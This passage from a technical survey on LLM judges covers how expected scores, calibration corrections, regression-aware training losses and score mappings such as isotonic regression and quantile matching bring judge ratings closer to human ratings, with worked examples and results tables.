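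When a judge reasons before scoring, it often puts nearly all the probability on one score. For example, once it has written that a response "meets the request, with small gaps", a 3 is almost certain. The probabilities at that point don't show that the model could have written a harsher explanation and given a 2.

### Repeated sampling

If an interface returns no probabilities, you can send the same prompt many times and average the scores, but the result depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 1, scores appear roughly in proportion to their probabilities, while at 0 every reply is normally the same. At 0.2, about 98% of the replies in the example above would be a 3, and the average would be 3.02 instead of 3.09.

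The example distribution has a standard deviation of 0.69, so the average of 20 replies has a standard error of about 0.16 points. With 64 replies, it falls to 0.09. Rare scores are harder to estimate. Each reply has a 2.2% chance of giving a score of 1, so 20 replies have a 64% chance of not including one.

Sampling also helps with judges that reason before scoring, because each reply contains a new explanation. The average score therefore reflects different lines of reasoning, while the probabilities after a single explanation depend on that explanation alone.

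Averaging many sampled scores can't separate solutions if a judge gives nearly all of them a 10. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) used judges to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. GPT-OSS judges used much of the range, while scores from two Qwen3 judges were mostly near 10. For the two GPT-OSS judges, the researchers averaged 64 replies per solution and repeated this with other prompts. The prompts changed the level of the scores, but rankings from different prompts correlated above 0.9.

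Asking the judge for its confidence takes less compute. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has the judge write a true-or-false verdict and a confidence score in a single reply. That score is the judge's own statement of its confidence, so it may differ from the token probability.

### Where the method began

G-Eval brought expected scores into wide use with LLM judges. Liu and colleagues noticed that one number, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, often dominated a judge's replies, and that whole-number scores produced many ties. They read the probability of each score directly from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 didn't provide probabilities at the time, so they estimated them by sampling 20 replies at a temperature of 1.

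These are the average correlations with human ratings on SummEval's four criteria:

| Judge | Spearman, plain score | Spearman, expected score | Kendall, plain score | Kendall, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.346 | 0.401 | 0.317 | 0.320 |
| GPT-4 | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.446 | 0.418 |

The gain was clear for GPT-3.5 but small for GPT-4, and GPT-4's Kendall correlation fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to ties, which their version of Kendall's correlation counts as neither right nor wrong. An expected score breaks most ties, so more pairs count as right or wrong.

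### The mean against the most probable score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* has the most detailed comparison of the mean (the expected score) with the mode (the most probable score). Four judges scored pairs of chatbot responses. Accuracy was how often the better response got the higher score, with a tie counted as half correct. Across two benchmarks and several kinds of prompt, the mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

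The table shows accuracy on one of the benchmarks, RewardBench, when judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Reasoning first: mode | Reasoning first: mean | No reasoning: mode | No reasoning: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

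Ties explain nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs. On those pairs, the mean earned 72% of the available points, compared with 50% for calling a tie. A gain of 22 points on 17% of the pairs adds 3.7 points to the total, and the actual difference was 4.0. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

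Breaking ties helps a judge choose between two responses, but it doesn't necessarily bring scores closer to human ratings. The paper also has a test on 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, each with several human ratings from 0 to 4. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the judge's prediction and the individual ratings of the same response. When the prediction is a single number, this is just its average distance from those ratings. A second version squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root, so large misses count for more. The results for helpfulness, converted to points, are:

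| Prediction | GPT-4o: distance | GPT-4o: squared version | Llama-3.1-8B: distance | Llama-3.1-8B: squared version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.87 | 1.24 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| Mean | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| Whole distribution | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.31 |

The mean did better than the mode on squared distance, as expected, since the mean minimises squared error, but the two hardly differed on plain distance. The whole distribution came closest to the human ratings, partly because a single number can't match several different ratings.

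The spread of a judge's probabilities is only weakly related to how much people disagree. The correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities and the spread of the human ratings was 0.24 for helpfulness and about zero for verbosity.

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that expected scores usually had a higher rank correlation with human labels than the most probable scores did. They tested six open judges on datasets that included SummEval and HelpSteer2. They tried five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one of 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Anyone using expected scores therefore still needs to choose a range.

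### Does reasoning help or hurt?

For all four judges in the RewardBench table, the mean was most accurate without reasoning. Removing the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average but the mode's by only 1.4. The probabilities were more spread out without reasoning, so the mean included more information that the mode ignores. On the 1–9 scale, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's probabilities was 0.82 points without reasoning and 0.31 with it.

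The experiment used one short explanation per score instead of averaging several. Its models dated from 2023 and 2024, and none had been trained to reason at length before answering. The result is therefore good evidence against reading probabilities after a single brief explanation, but weak evidence against reasoning in general.

Other studies have found mixed results on whether explanations help. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) had a 32-billion-parameter judge score texts from 0 to 2, and its scores agreed better with human annotations when it gave the score before the explanation. Leaving out the explanation cut replies from about 150 tokens to 10. By contrast, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing explanations often made judges' verdicts less consistent. On hard comparisons, the weaker Qwen3-30B became much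 less stable, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as stable or improved. However, this result concerns consistency rather than agreement with humans, and it is based on written verdicts rather than probabilities.

### Expected scores on finer scales

An expected score is already fractional, so it gains less from a scale with more levels. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared a 1–9 scale with a 1–99 scale. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench without reasoning.

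| Method | GPT-4o: 1–9 | GPT-4o: 1–99 | Llama-3.1-8B: 1–9 | Llama-3.1-8B: 1–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2% | 86.5% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |

Only the rounded mean improved on the finer scale, because rounding to one of 99 levels creates fewer ties than rounding to one of nine. GPT-4o's mode tied more often on the 1–99 scale, in 20% of pairs instead of 17%, probably because the model favors round numbers. In a related test with reasoning, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 each, and the numbers next to them only 0.002. If you can read the probabilities, a nine-point scale with expected scores is therefore a better choice than a hundred-point scale with plain replies.

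### Number preference before and after instruction tuning

Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, investigated whether number preference comes from instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a raw language model, which only continues text, to follow requests. They compared four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after this stage, which can also include training on human preferences. The models scored translations in seven language pairs and grammar corrections in English and Japanese on a scale from 0 to 9. Each score was the average of ten replies at a temperature of 0.7.

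The scores were spread out before tuning but clustered around 8 afterwards. The tuned distributions looked similar across language pairs, even where the human distributions differed. The most common score varies between experiments, however. In *CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024), a model grading essays from 1 to 100 gave 65 most often.

Sato and colleagues measured the clustering with kurtosis:

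kurtosis = (average of (x − m)⁴) / s⁴ − 3

Here x is a text's score, m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is high when most scores are close together and a few are relatively far away. If a judge gives 96% of texts an 8 and the rest a 3, kurtosis is about 20.

These are the results for English–German translation, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48:

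| Model | Kurtosis before tuning | Kurtosis after | Pearson's r before | Pearson's r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(The paper gives Qwen2's value after tuning as 21.05 in one table and 4.21 in two others. The first is identical to Llama's and looks like a copying error.)

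Tuning made the scores more clustered but usually more accurate. Across the seven language pairs, it raised the correlation with human scores in 24 of 28 cases, and all four exceptions involved Gemma. Sato and colleagues suggest that the untuned models' scores varied because those models followed the instructions poorly and answered partly at random.

They also report a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and accuracy, measured as Pearson's r with human scores. They suggest using kurtosis to choose a judge when no human ratings are available. That is risky because some of the relationship may come from the datasets. If nearly all the translations in a set are good, a judge's scores should cluster, and the narrow spread of quality also lowers r. English–German had the most clustered human scores of the seven language pairs.

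Second, kurtosis does not measure how much of the scale a judge uses. In the example above, kurtosis would still be about 20 if the remaining 4% of texts got a 7 instead of a 3. A judge that gave half the texts a 7 and half an 8 would have a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value, while using only two of the ten scores.

### Mixed results from three remedies

Sato and colleagues tried to reduce the clustering of the tuned models' scores on English–German translation and English grammar correction. Raising the temperature spread the scores out, but the correlation was highest at the starting temperature of 0.7 for three of the four models and at 1.0 for Gemma.

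Another remedy was distribution reweighting, which the paper calls distribution calibration. It compares how often the judge gives each score across many texts, p(y), with how often people do, q(y). Each of the judge's ten replies then gets a weight proportional to q(y)/p(y), and the final score is the weighted average.

Suppose a judge gives 60% of texts an 8 and 5% a 6, while people give 30% an 8 and 15% a 6. An 8 then gets a weight of 0.5 and a 6 gets a weight of 3. If a text has nine replies of 8 and one of 6, its plain average is 7.8 and its reweighted average is 7.2. If all ten replies are 8, both averages are 8, whatever the weights.

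The table shows each value before and after reweighting.

| Model | Translation: kurtosis | Translation: r | Grammar: kurtosis | Grammar: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 128.2 → 47.9 | 0.081 → 0.076 | 1.0 → 2.1 | 0.428 → 0.430 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9 → 3.4 | 0.198 → 0.147 | 8.5 → 0.1 | 0.250 → 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.1 → 11.9 | 0.347 → 0.380 | 3.5 → 1.0 | 0.180 → 0.021 |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.2 → 2.7 | 0.375 → 0.377 | 2.2 → 8.2 | 0.369 → 0.353 |

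Kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases. In those six, the correlation rose three times and fell three times.

Sato and colleagues report that changing the range worked best overall, but the best range varied by task and model. On grammar, moving from 0–9 to 1–5 raised Llama's correlation from 0.18 to 0.25 but lowered Qwen2's from 0.37 to 0.35. On translation, Gemma did better on 1–100 than on 0–9, while Llama and Qwen2 did best on 0–9. They describe the method as a heuristic that needs tuning for each task.

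### Measuring number preference with random numbers

Asato and colleagues measure number preference directly by asking the judge for random numbers. A model with no preference would give every number on the scale the same probability, so any departure from that shows which numbers it favours. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a random whole number within the judge's range, using ten differently worded prompts.
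2. Average the probabilities of each number y over the prompts. This gives P_random(y).
3. Compute a correction for each number, where U(y) is the equal share, such as 0.2 on a five-point scale:

   B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y)

4. When the judge scores a text, add λ × B(y) to the logit of each score. Logits are the raw values that the model converts into probabilities.
5. Convert the corrected logits to probabilities and compute the expected score.

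The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. Adding to a logit multiplies the probability, so the correction multiplies each score's probability by (U/P_random)^λ before renormalising.

Suppose a judge gives a text a 40% chance of a 4 and a 60% chance of a 5, for an expected score of 4.6. When asked for random numbers from 1 to 5, the same model picks 5 half the time and 4 only 12.5% of the time. With λ at 1, the correction multiplies the probability of a 5 by 0.4 and the probability of a 4 by 1.6. After renormalising, a 4 has a 73% chance and the expected score is 4.27. With λ at 0.5, the expected score is 4.43.

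Preferences differed between the five open models in the study. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B favoured the top of the range, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B often favoured 1. Putting the scoring instructions before the request for a random number changed the preferences considerably. Measuring preferences this way, in the context of the task, usually gave better scores.

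### Random numbers against other corrections

Asato and colleagues also tested distribution reweighting and an older method, contextual calibration. Contextual calibration gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and treats the resulting probabilities as its preference. All three methods multiply the probability of each score by a factor that is the same for every text:

| Method | Factor for score y | Information needed |
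|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 1 / probability of y for an empty input | an empty input |
| Distribution reweighting | q(y) / p(y) | how often people and the judge give each score |
| Random numbers | (U(y) / P_random(y))^λ | random-number prompts, plus rated texts to choose λ |

Contrastive decoding, described earlier, differs because its correction comes from a smaller model that is given the same text, so the correction changes from text to text.

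The next table shows results averaged over the five judges. The random-number column uses the version with task instructions. SemRel2024 is a set of sentence pairs that people rated by how closely related their meanings are.

| Dataset and measure | Uncorrected | Contextual | Reweighted | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval coherence, Spearman | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.380 |
| SummEval coherence, MSE | 2.15 | 1.40 | 1.94 | 1.02 |
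| STS-B, Spearman | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.715 |
| STS-B, MSE | 3.01 | 1.49 | 2.36 | 1.57 |
| SemRel2024, Spearman | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.617 |
| SemRel2024, MSE | 2.86 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, Spearman | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness, MSE | 1.75 | 1.87 | 2.43 | 1.69 |

The SummEval result is the most useful for matching human scores, because the random-number correction reduced the squared error of all five judges. Qwen's error fell from 1.22 to 0.84 and Prometheus's from 2.14 to 1.17.

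On STS-B, most of the average gain comes from one judge, Llama. Its Spearman correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47 and its squared error fell from 9.12 to 2.25, but even after the correction it judged sentence similarity much worse than the other four. Without Llama, the average correlation rises only from 0.755 to 0.776 and the average error falls only from 1.48 to 1.40.

Contextual calibration had a lower average error than the random-number method on both sentence datasets, and it doesn't need rated texts. Its weakness is that the empty input it uses may deserve a particular score. If a judge gives "N/A" a 1 for coherence, that score may be correct, and the method would then treat a sound judgement as a preference for the number 1. Asking for a random number avoids this problem, but it isn't a scoring task, so the preference it reveals may not be the one that affects scores.

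That seems to have happened on HelpSteer2, where four of the judges overused the score of 3. The models seldom chose 3 when asked for random numbers, so the correction treated it as underused and raised its probability further. The average error fell slightly, from 1.75 to 1.69, but Pearson's correlation also fell, from 0.184 to 0.177. Spearman's correlation rose slightly, but by less than with contextual calibration.

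The strength of the correction, λ, is also hard to set. Asato and colleagues chose λ between 0.1 and 1 using rated texts that they kept out of the test. When they allowed values up to 10, the average Spearman correlation on SummEval fell from 0.380 to 0.314. The best λ on one set of summaries was a poor choice for the others.

### Why a more even distribution may be no more accurate

Spreading out a judge's scores makes them more accurate only if the judge's probabilities already distinguish good texts from bad ones. Suppose a judge gives one text a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 6, and another a 99% chance of an 8 and a 1% chance of a 6. The most probable score is 8 for both. If a correction multiplies the probability of a 6 by 20, the most probable score becomes 6 for the first text and stays at 8 for the second.

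The correction made the scores more varied by enlarging a difference that was already there. The expected scores of the two texts were 7.80 and 7.98 before the correction and 6.62 and 7.66 after it, so the gap grew from 0.18 to 1.04 and the order stayed the same. If people rated the first text higher, the correction made the error worse. If the judge had given both texts the same probabilities, no fixed set of factors could have separated them.

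*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) similarly argues that when a model chooses among labels, removing its constant preference for one label can reveal a hidden correct answer but can't add reasoning the model lacks. The tests gave no good evidence of hidden correct answers in Pythia, a family of open models.

An even distribution can also be the wrong target. If people give most texts a 4, an accurate judge should too, and flattening its scores would move them away from the human scores. Distribution reweighting avoids this error because it uses the human distribution as its target, but it can still change the scores of the wrong texts. On SummEval, it raised Qwen's squared error from 1.22 to 3.50 and lowered its Spearman correlation from 0.464 to 0.311.

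## Judges trained to predict scores on a given scale

Unlike changing a prompt, a range or a set of probabilities, training changes the judge's weights, so the judge learns a scale from thousands of scored texts. How well it learns the distances between scores depends on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

### Why next-token training ignores distance

Language models normally learn to predict the next token with a loss called cross-entropy. For a text with human score y, cross-entropy is −log p(y), so it depends only on the probability of the correct score. Suppose the human score is 5 and two models each give it a probability of 0.6:

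| Model's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Expected score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on 5, 0.4 on 4 | 0.51 | 4.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 on 5, 0.4 on 1 | 0.51 | 3.4 | 2.56 |

Cross-entropy is the same for both models, although the second is much further from the human score. With enough similar texts, cross-entropy would distinguish the models, because people would give some of those texts a 4 and almost none a 1. But real training data is limited, and the learned probabilities are never exactly right.

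*Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model with nearly perfect cross-entropy can still make large errors. The proof uses texts on which people split between two distant scores. If 55% of people give a text 0 and 45% give it 4, a model that reverses these percentages has a cross-entropy only 0.02 above the minimum. However, its most probable score is 4, while the human mean is 1.8. Its expected score, 2.2, is closer but still off by 0.4. Few real texts split people like this, so the proof describes a worst case.

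### Training the expected score directly

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), the remedy that Lukasik and colleagues propose, replaces cross-entropy with the squared error of the expected score:

loss = (human score − Σ s × p(s))²

For each training text, the software takes the model's probability for every score token, computes the expected score, and adjusts the model's weights to bring the expected score closer to the human score. The trained judge also reports expected scores. Lukasik and colleagues had earlier computed expected scores without training the model.

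RAFT can learn fractional labels such as 3.67 using whole-number tokens, provided the tokens include the lowest and highest possible scores. However, its loss constrains only the mean of the predicted scores. If the human score is 3, a model that puts all its probability on 3 has the same loss as one that puts half on 1 and half on 5. After RAFT, a judge's probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to how much people would disagree.

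The main tests used Google's Gemma-2 models on STS-B and on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the reviewer's star rating. The table shows root mean squared error (RMSE) in points for STS-B and for reviews of wireless products. A regression head, also trained on squared error, is an added layer that turns the model's internal representation of a text into a single number.

| Method | STS-B, 2B | STS-B, 9B | Reviews, 2B | Reviews, 9B |
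|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, plain score | 1.10 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cross-entropy, plain score | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Cross-entropy, expected score | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Regression head | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| RAFT | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training brought most of the improvement on STS-B, where RAFT added little, but the choice of loss mattered much more on the reviews. Differences in strictness and spread affect RMSE, so these results are better evidence of matching a scale than a correlation would be.

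RAFT's lead over a regression head was small, and with the 27-billion-parameter model the head did better on music reviews, at 0.47 against RAFT's 0.49. Lukasik and colleagues attribute the lead to the fact that a language model can already predict a score token before fine-tuning, while a new head must be trained from scratch. In support of this, the head beat RAFT when both started from random weights.

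Cross-entropy does not always perform worse than squared error. In *Decoding-Based Regression*, Song and Bahri (2025) found that models trained with cross-entropy to write out numbers matched standard regression heads on standard regression tasks. These models can also represent a whole distribution of values, which RAFT doesn't train a judge to do.

### Adding written reasoning

RAFT judges give a score without explaining it first. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, add reasoning by combining two losses, cross-entropy for the written explanation and score, and squared error for the expected score. Training has two stages:

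1. Train a base model on explanations written by GPT-4, together with the correct scores.
2. Have this model write its own explanation for every training text. Discard the scores it gives, attach the correct ones, and train a fresh copy of the base model on the result.

The second stage is needed because the judge will have to score from its own explanations. After the first stage, the model's RMSE on the training texts was 0.12 given GPT-4's explanations but 0.63 given its own. After the second stage, the RMSE was 0.45 with both the explanations used in training and new ones.

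The training data was Feedback Collection, about 100,000 examples scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4 generated all of it, including the scores. The four test sets were Feedback Bench (1,000 responses from the same source), FLASK (2,000), and versions of Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench with 320 responses each. These are the average Pearson correlations for Mistral-7B:

| Loss | Explanations in training | Score reported | Correlation |
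|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | plain | 0.488 |
| RAFT | none | expected | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | plain | 0.557 |
| Combined | GPT-4's | expected | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | model's own | plain | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | model's own | expected | 0.617 |
| Combined (TRACT) | model's own | expected | 0.650 |

With the model's own explanations, switching from plain to expected scores added 0.096 and switching to the combined loss added another 0.033, so most of the gain came from how the judge's score was read. With the combined loss, reasoning helped only after the second stage. Without that stage, the combined loss did worse than RAFT with no reasoning.

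Two shortcuts failed. Continuing training from the first-stage model instead of restarting from the base model lowered the correlation to 0.515. Training first with cross-entropy and then with squared error alone damaged the explanations, which often ran on or never reached the phrase that introduces the score.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation was 0.675 for TRACT, 0.642 for RAFT and 0.574 for ordinary training with reasoning. But much of this correlation reflects agreement with other models, because the target scores for all four test sets came from commercial models and only FLASK also has human scores.

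### Rewards and losses that count distance

TRACT treats every explanation its first-stage model writes as a good example, even one that leads to the wrong score. Reinforcement learning can instead favour the explanations that lead to accurate scores. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common reward is 1 for the exact score and 0 for anything else, so if the human score is 5, predicting 4 gets the same reward as predicting 1.

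*REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the squared error of the expected score, plus a term for the probability of the correct score. Each update makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely and, like RAFT, adjusts the score probabilities directly.

A Mistral-7B judge trained with TRACT had an average correlation of 0.632. Further training with an exact-match reward raised this to 0.641, while REAL raised it to 0.679. Penalising the distance between the most probable score and the correct one gave only 0.634. The starting model already got many scores right, and under this penalty, replies with the same most probable score earn the same reward. REAL can still distinguish a reply with an expected score of 4.99 from one with 4.70. It also cut the mean absolute error from 0.81 to 0.70 points.

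*FairJudge* (2026) uses a simpler distance-based reward for its scoring tasks. The reward falls in proportion to the gap between the judge's whole-number score and the reference score, down to a minimum of zero. A near miss receives some reward, but two replies that give the same score still receive the same reward.

Training on another model's scores can make a strong model worse at ranking unfamiliar texts. For Qwen3-32B, REAL raised the average Pearson correlation from 0.527 to 0.710. On FLASK, however, the untrained model had a Spearman correlation of 0.604, compared with 0.586 after REAL and 0.529 after RAFT.

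Other recent losses soften the penalty for large errors. For text-only essays, *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) adds a smooth L1 penalty on the expected score to cross-entropy. In its standard form, this penalty is half the squared error for misses below 1 point and the absolute error minus 0.5 for larger ones. The two models in the first example would receive penalties of 0.08 and 1.10. Because the loss keeps cross-entropy, it encourages sensible probabilities as well as the right mean.

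The Huber loss works in much the same way. A few unusual human ratings influence it less than they influence squared error. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu and colleagues use it to train a separate model that combines the outputs of several judges, while the judges stay unchanged.

### Judges tied to one scale

Prometheus 2 is a family of open judges that score from 1 to 5 in whole numbers. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) trained one model on Feedback Collection and another on 200,000 comparisons between two responses, then merged their weights. Feedback Collection has 20,000 examples of each score, which prevents the judge from favouring a score just because it was common in training. But human ratings are rarely spread this evenly, so a judge trained this way doesn't learn how often people give each score.

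The scoring prompt includes a rubric that describes each of the five scores. Kim and colleagues tested the judges on rubrics that were not in the training data. On Feedback Bench, the 7B judge's scores had a correlation of 0.882 with GPT-4's. On FLASK, their correlation with human ratings was 0.545, compared with 0.377 for Mistral-7B without this training and 0.679 for a 2023 version of GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's scores brought the judge closer to human ratings, but its agreement with people was much weaker than the Feedback Bench result suggests.

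There is less evidence on other ranges. In the RewardBench tests described earlier, Prometheus-2-7B scored responses from 1 to 9 and picked the better one slightly more often than an ordinary Mistral-7B did. The judge could still rank responses on an unfamiliar range, but without a matching test on 1–5, it is unclear how much the change of range reduced its accuracy.

Training a judge on a 1–5 scale does not guarantee that its scores will match other people's 1–5 ratings. When Asato and colleagues ran Prometheus on SummEval, its squared error before correction was about 75% larger than that of Qwen2.5-14B, a bigger general-purpose model. Their prompt differed from the format Prometheus was trained on, which may explain part of its poor result.

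Reward models with a regression head are tied even more tightly to their scale. Wang and colleagues added a layer to Llama 3 70B that outputs five numbers, one for each HelpSteer2 attribute, and trained the model with squared error on the 0–4 ratings. The scale is built into the weights, so changing the prompt can't change it, and the only way to get 1–5 scores is to convert the outputs afterwards.

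Many other reward models learn only which of two responses people preferred. Adding a constant to both scores for the same request doesn't change the training loss in that case, so a 4 on one request may not be better than a 2 on another. Regression on ratings puts scores for different requests on the same scale. However, Wang and colleagues evaluated their reward models by how often the better response got the higher score. The Llama model scored the better response higher 88.8% of the time, which doesn't show how close its scores were to the human ratings.

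### Training compared with leaving the judge unchanged

Training needs more labels than fitting a correction, though not always many more. Cutting RAFT's STS-B training set from 4,887 examples to 1,000 raised the 9B model's RMSE only from 0.51 to 0.56. Collecting good labels is the larger expense. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.4 annotators per response, and its final dataset left out about half of the annotations. By contrast, *CORDIAL* (2026) keeps the judge fixed and estimates a five-parameter correction from a few labels.

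Training a small model takes a moderate amount of computing. TRACT took about 100 hours on one graphics card. Zhang and colleagues report 100 GPU-hours for REAL with a 7B model and 500 with a 32B model, on more powerful cards. A team has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a new base model. A new rubric may not require retraining if the judge reads rubrics from its prompt, as Prometheus does, but a HelpSteer2 reward model has no rubric in its prompt to replace. RAFT and similar methods also need access to the model's weights, which companies usually withhold for their best models.

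Training a judge is most justified when it ranks texts in the wrong order, because no order-preserving correction can fix that. If the ranking is already good and only the scale is off, fitting a correction takes fewer resources. Subasic and colleagues found that such corrections also narrow the error gap between small and large judges, which removes one reason to train a small judge.

A trained judge also learns how its raters use the scale. HelpSteer2's annotators were about 1,000 people in the United States, and the vendor removed those who consistently disagreed with the rest. For responses with extra ratings, the dataset keeps only the three closest ratings. The last filtering round dropped about 10% of the samples because of disagreement, which alone raised quadratic weighted kappa for helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791. A model trained on these labels therefore learns the scale as used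 by raters who agreed with one another. A company with stricter raters would have to retrain the model on their ratings or correct its scores afterwards.

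## Studies that fit a mapping from judge scores to human scores

When a judge ranks texts well but uses the scale differently from human raters, you can leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. You fit a mapping on a calibration set, a group of texts with both judge and human scores, and apply it to the judge's scores for texts that no human has rated.

Linear rescaling needs no human scores, but the rescaled judge scores can still differ greatly from human scores. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) converted a judge's 0–1 scores to the 1–5 scale used by the human raters. After conversion, the judge's average scores for five language models differed from the human averages by a mean of 0.91 points.

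### Mappings that use one judge score

Suppose a judge scores ten texts from 0 to 10 and people score the same texts from 0 to 4:

| Judge score | Human scores for those texts | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0, 2 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 3 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.00 |
| 9 | 2 | 2.00 |

The judge's scores have a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92, while the human scores have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.14. Linear rescaling multiplies the judge's scores by 0.4, which gives a mean of 2.96, 0.86 above the human mean.

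A constant offset shifts every score by the difference between the two means. Here it subtracts 0.86 from each rescaled score, so an 8, which rescales to 3.2, becomes 2.34. The right offset depends on the judge. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B gave scores averaging 23.0 points higher than people's, and Qwen2.5-7B gave scores averaging 9.5 points higher. Subtracting those amounts would remove both biases but leave the judges' correlations with human ratings at 0.28 and 0.34.

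An affine fit also stretches or shrinks the scores. Least squares chooses the line a + b × j with the smallest squared error:

b = cov(h, j) / s_j²

a = m_h − b × m_j

In the example, the covariance is 0.56 and s_j² is 0.84, so b is 0.67 and a is −2.83. A judge score of 8 becomes 2.50. This line applies to the 0–10 scores without separate rescaling.

Matching mean and spread uses a steeper line:

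corrected score = m_h + (s_h / s_j) × (j − m_j)

Its slope is 1.24, while the least-squares slope is 1.24 multiplied by the correlation, 0.54. A judge score of 9 becomes 4.08, which has to be clipped to 4.

Isotonic regression drops the straight line and requires only that a higher judge score never leads to a lower corrected score. The usual algorithm works as follows:

1. Average the human scores for each judge score.
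2. Look for neighbouring averages in the wrong order.
3. Merge them into one average, counting every text equally.
4. Repeat until no average is lower than the one before it.

Here the average for 9 is below the average for 8. Merging the five texts gives 14/5, so both judge scores become 2.8.

### Quantile matching step by step

Quantile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same position in the human distribution. In the example, 10% of the human scores are 0, 30% are at most 1, 60% are at most 2, 90% are at most 3, and all are at most 4. For each judge score, you find the share of judge scores at or below it. The corrected score is the lowest human score with at least that share of human scores at or below it.

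| Judge score | Number of texts | Share at or below | Corrected score | Linear rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 50% | 2 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 90% | 3 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 4 | 3.6 |

The corrected scores cover most of the human range, although the judge used only four neighbouring scores. They can't reproduce the human distribution exactly, because four judge scores can't become five different human scores, and no text gets a 0.

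The next table compares all the mappings on the ten texts.

| Mapping | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean squared error | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rescaling | 2.40 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.60 | 1.72 | 0.94 |
| Rescaling and offset | 1.54 | 1.94 | 2.34 | 2.74 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Affine fit | 1.17 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Mean and spread | 0.37 | 1.60 | 2.84 | 4.00 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
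| Isotonic regression | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Quantile matching | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

Isotonic regression has the smallest squared error, and quantile matching comes closest to the human distribution. This is the conflict between error and spread derived earlier. Isotonic regression's advantage in error would probably shrink on new texts, because it fits these ten more closely than the other methods do.

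Quantile matching doesn't use the pairing between judge and human scores. If you shuffled the human scores among the ten texts, the map would stay the same, even though the judge's scores would no longer predict the human ones. You therefore need paired scores to check the map, though not to fit it.

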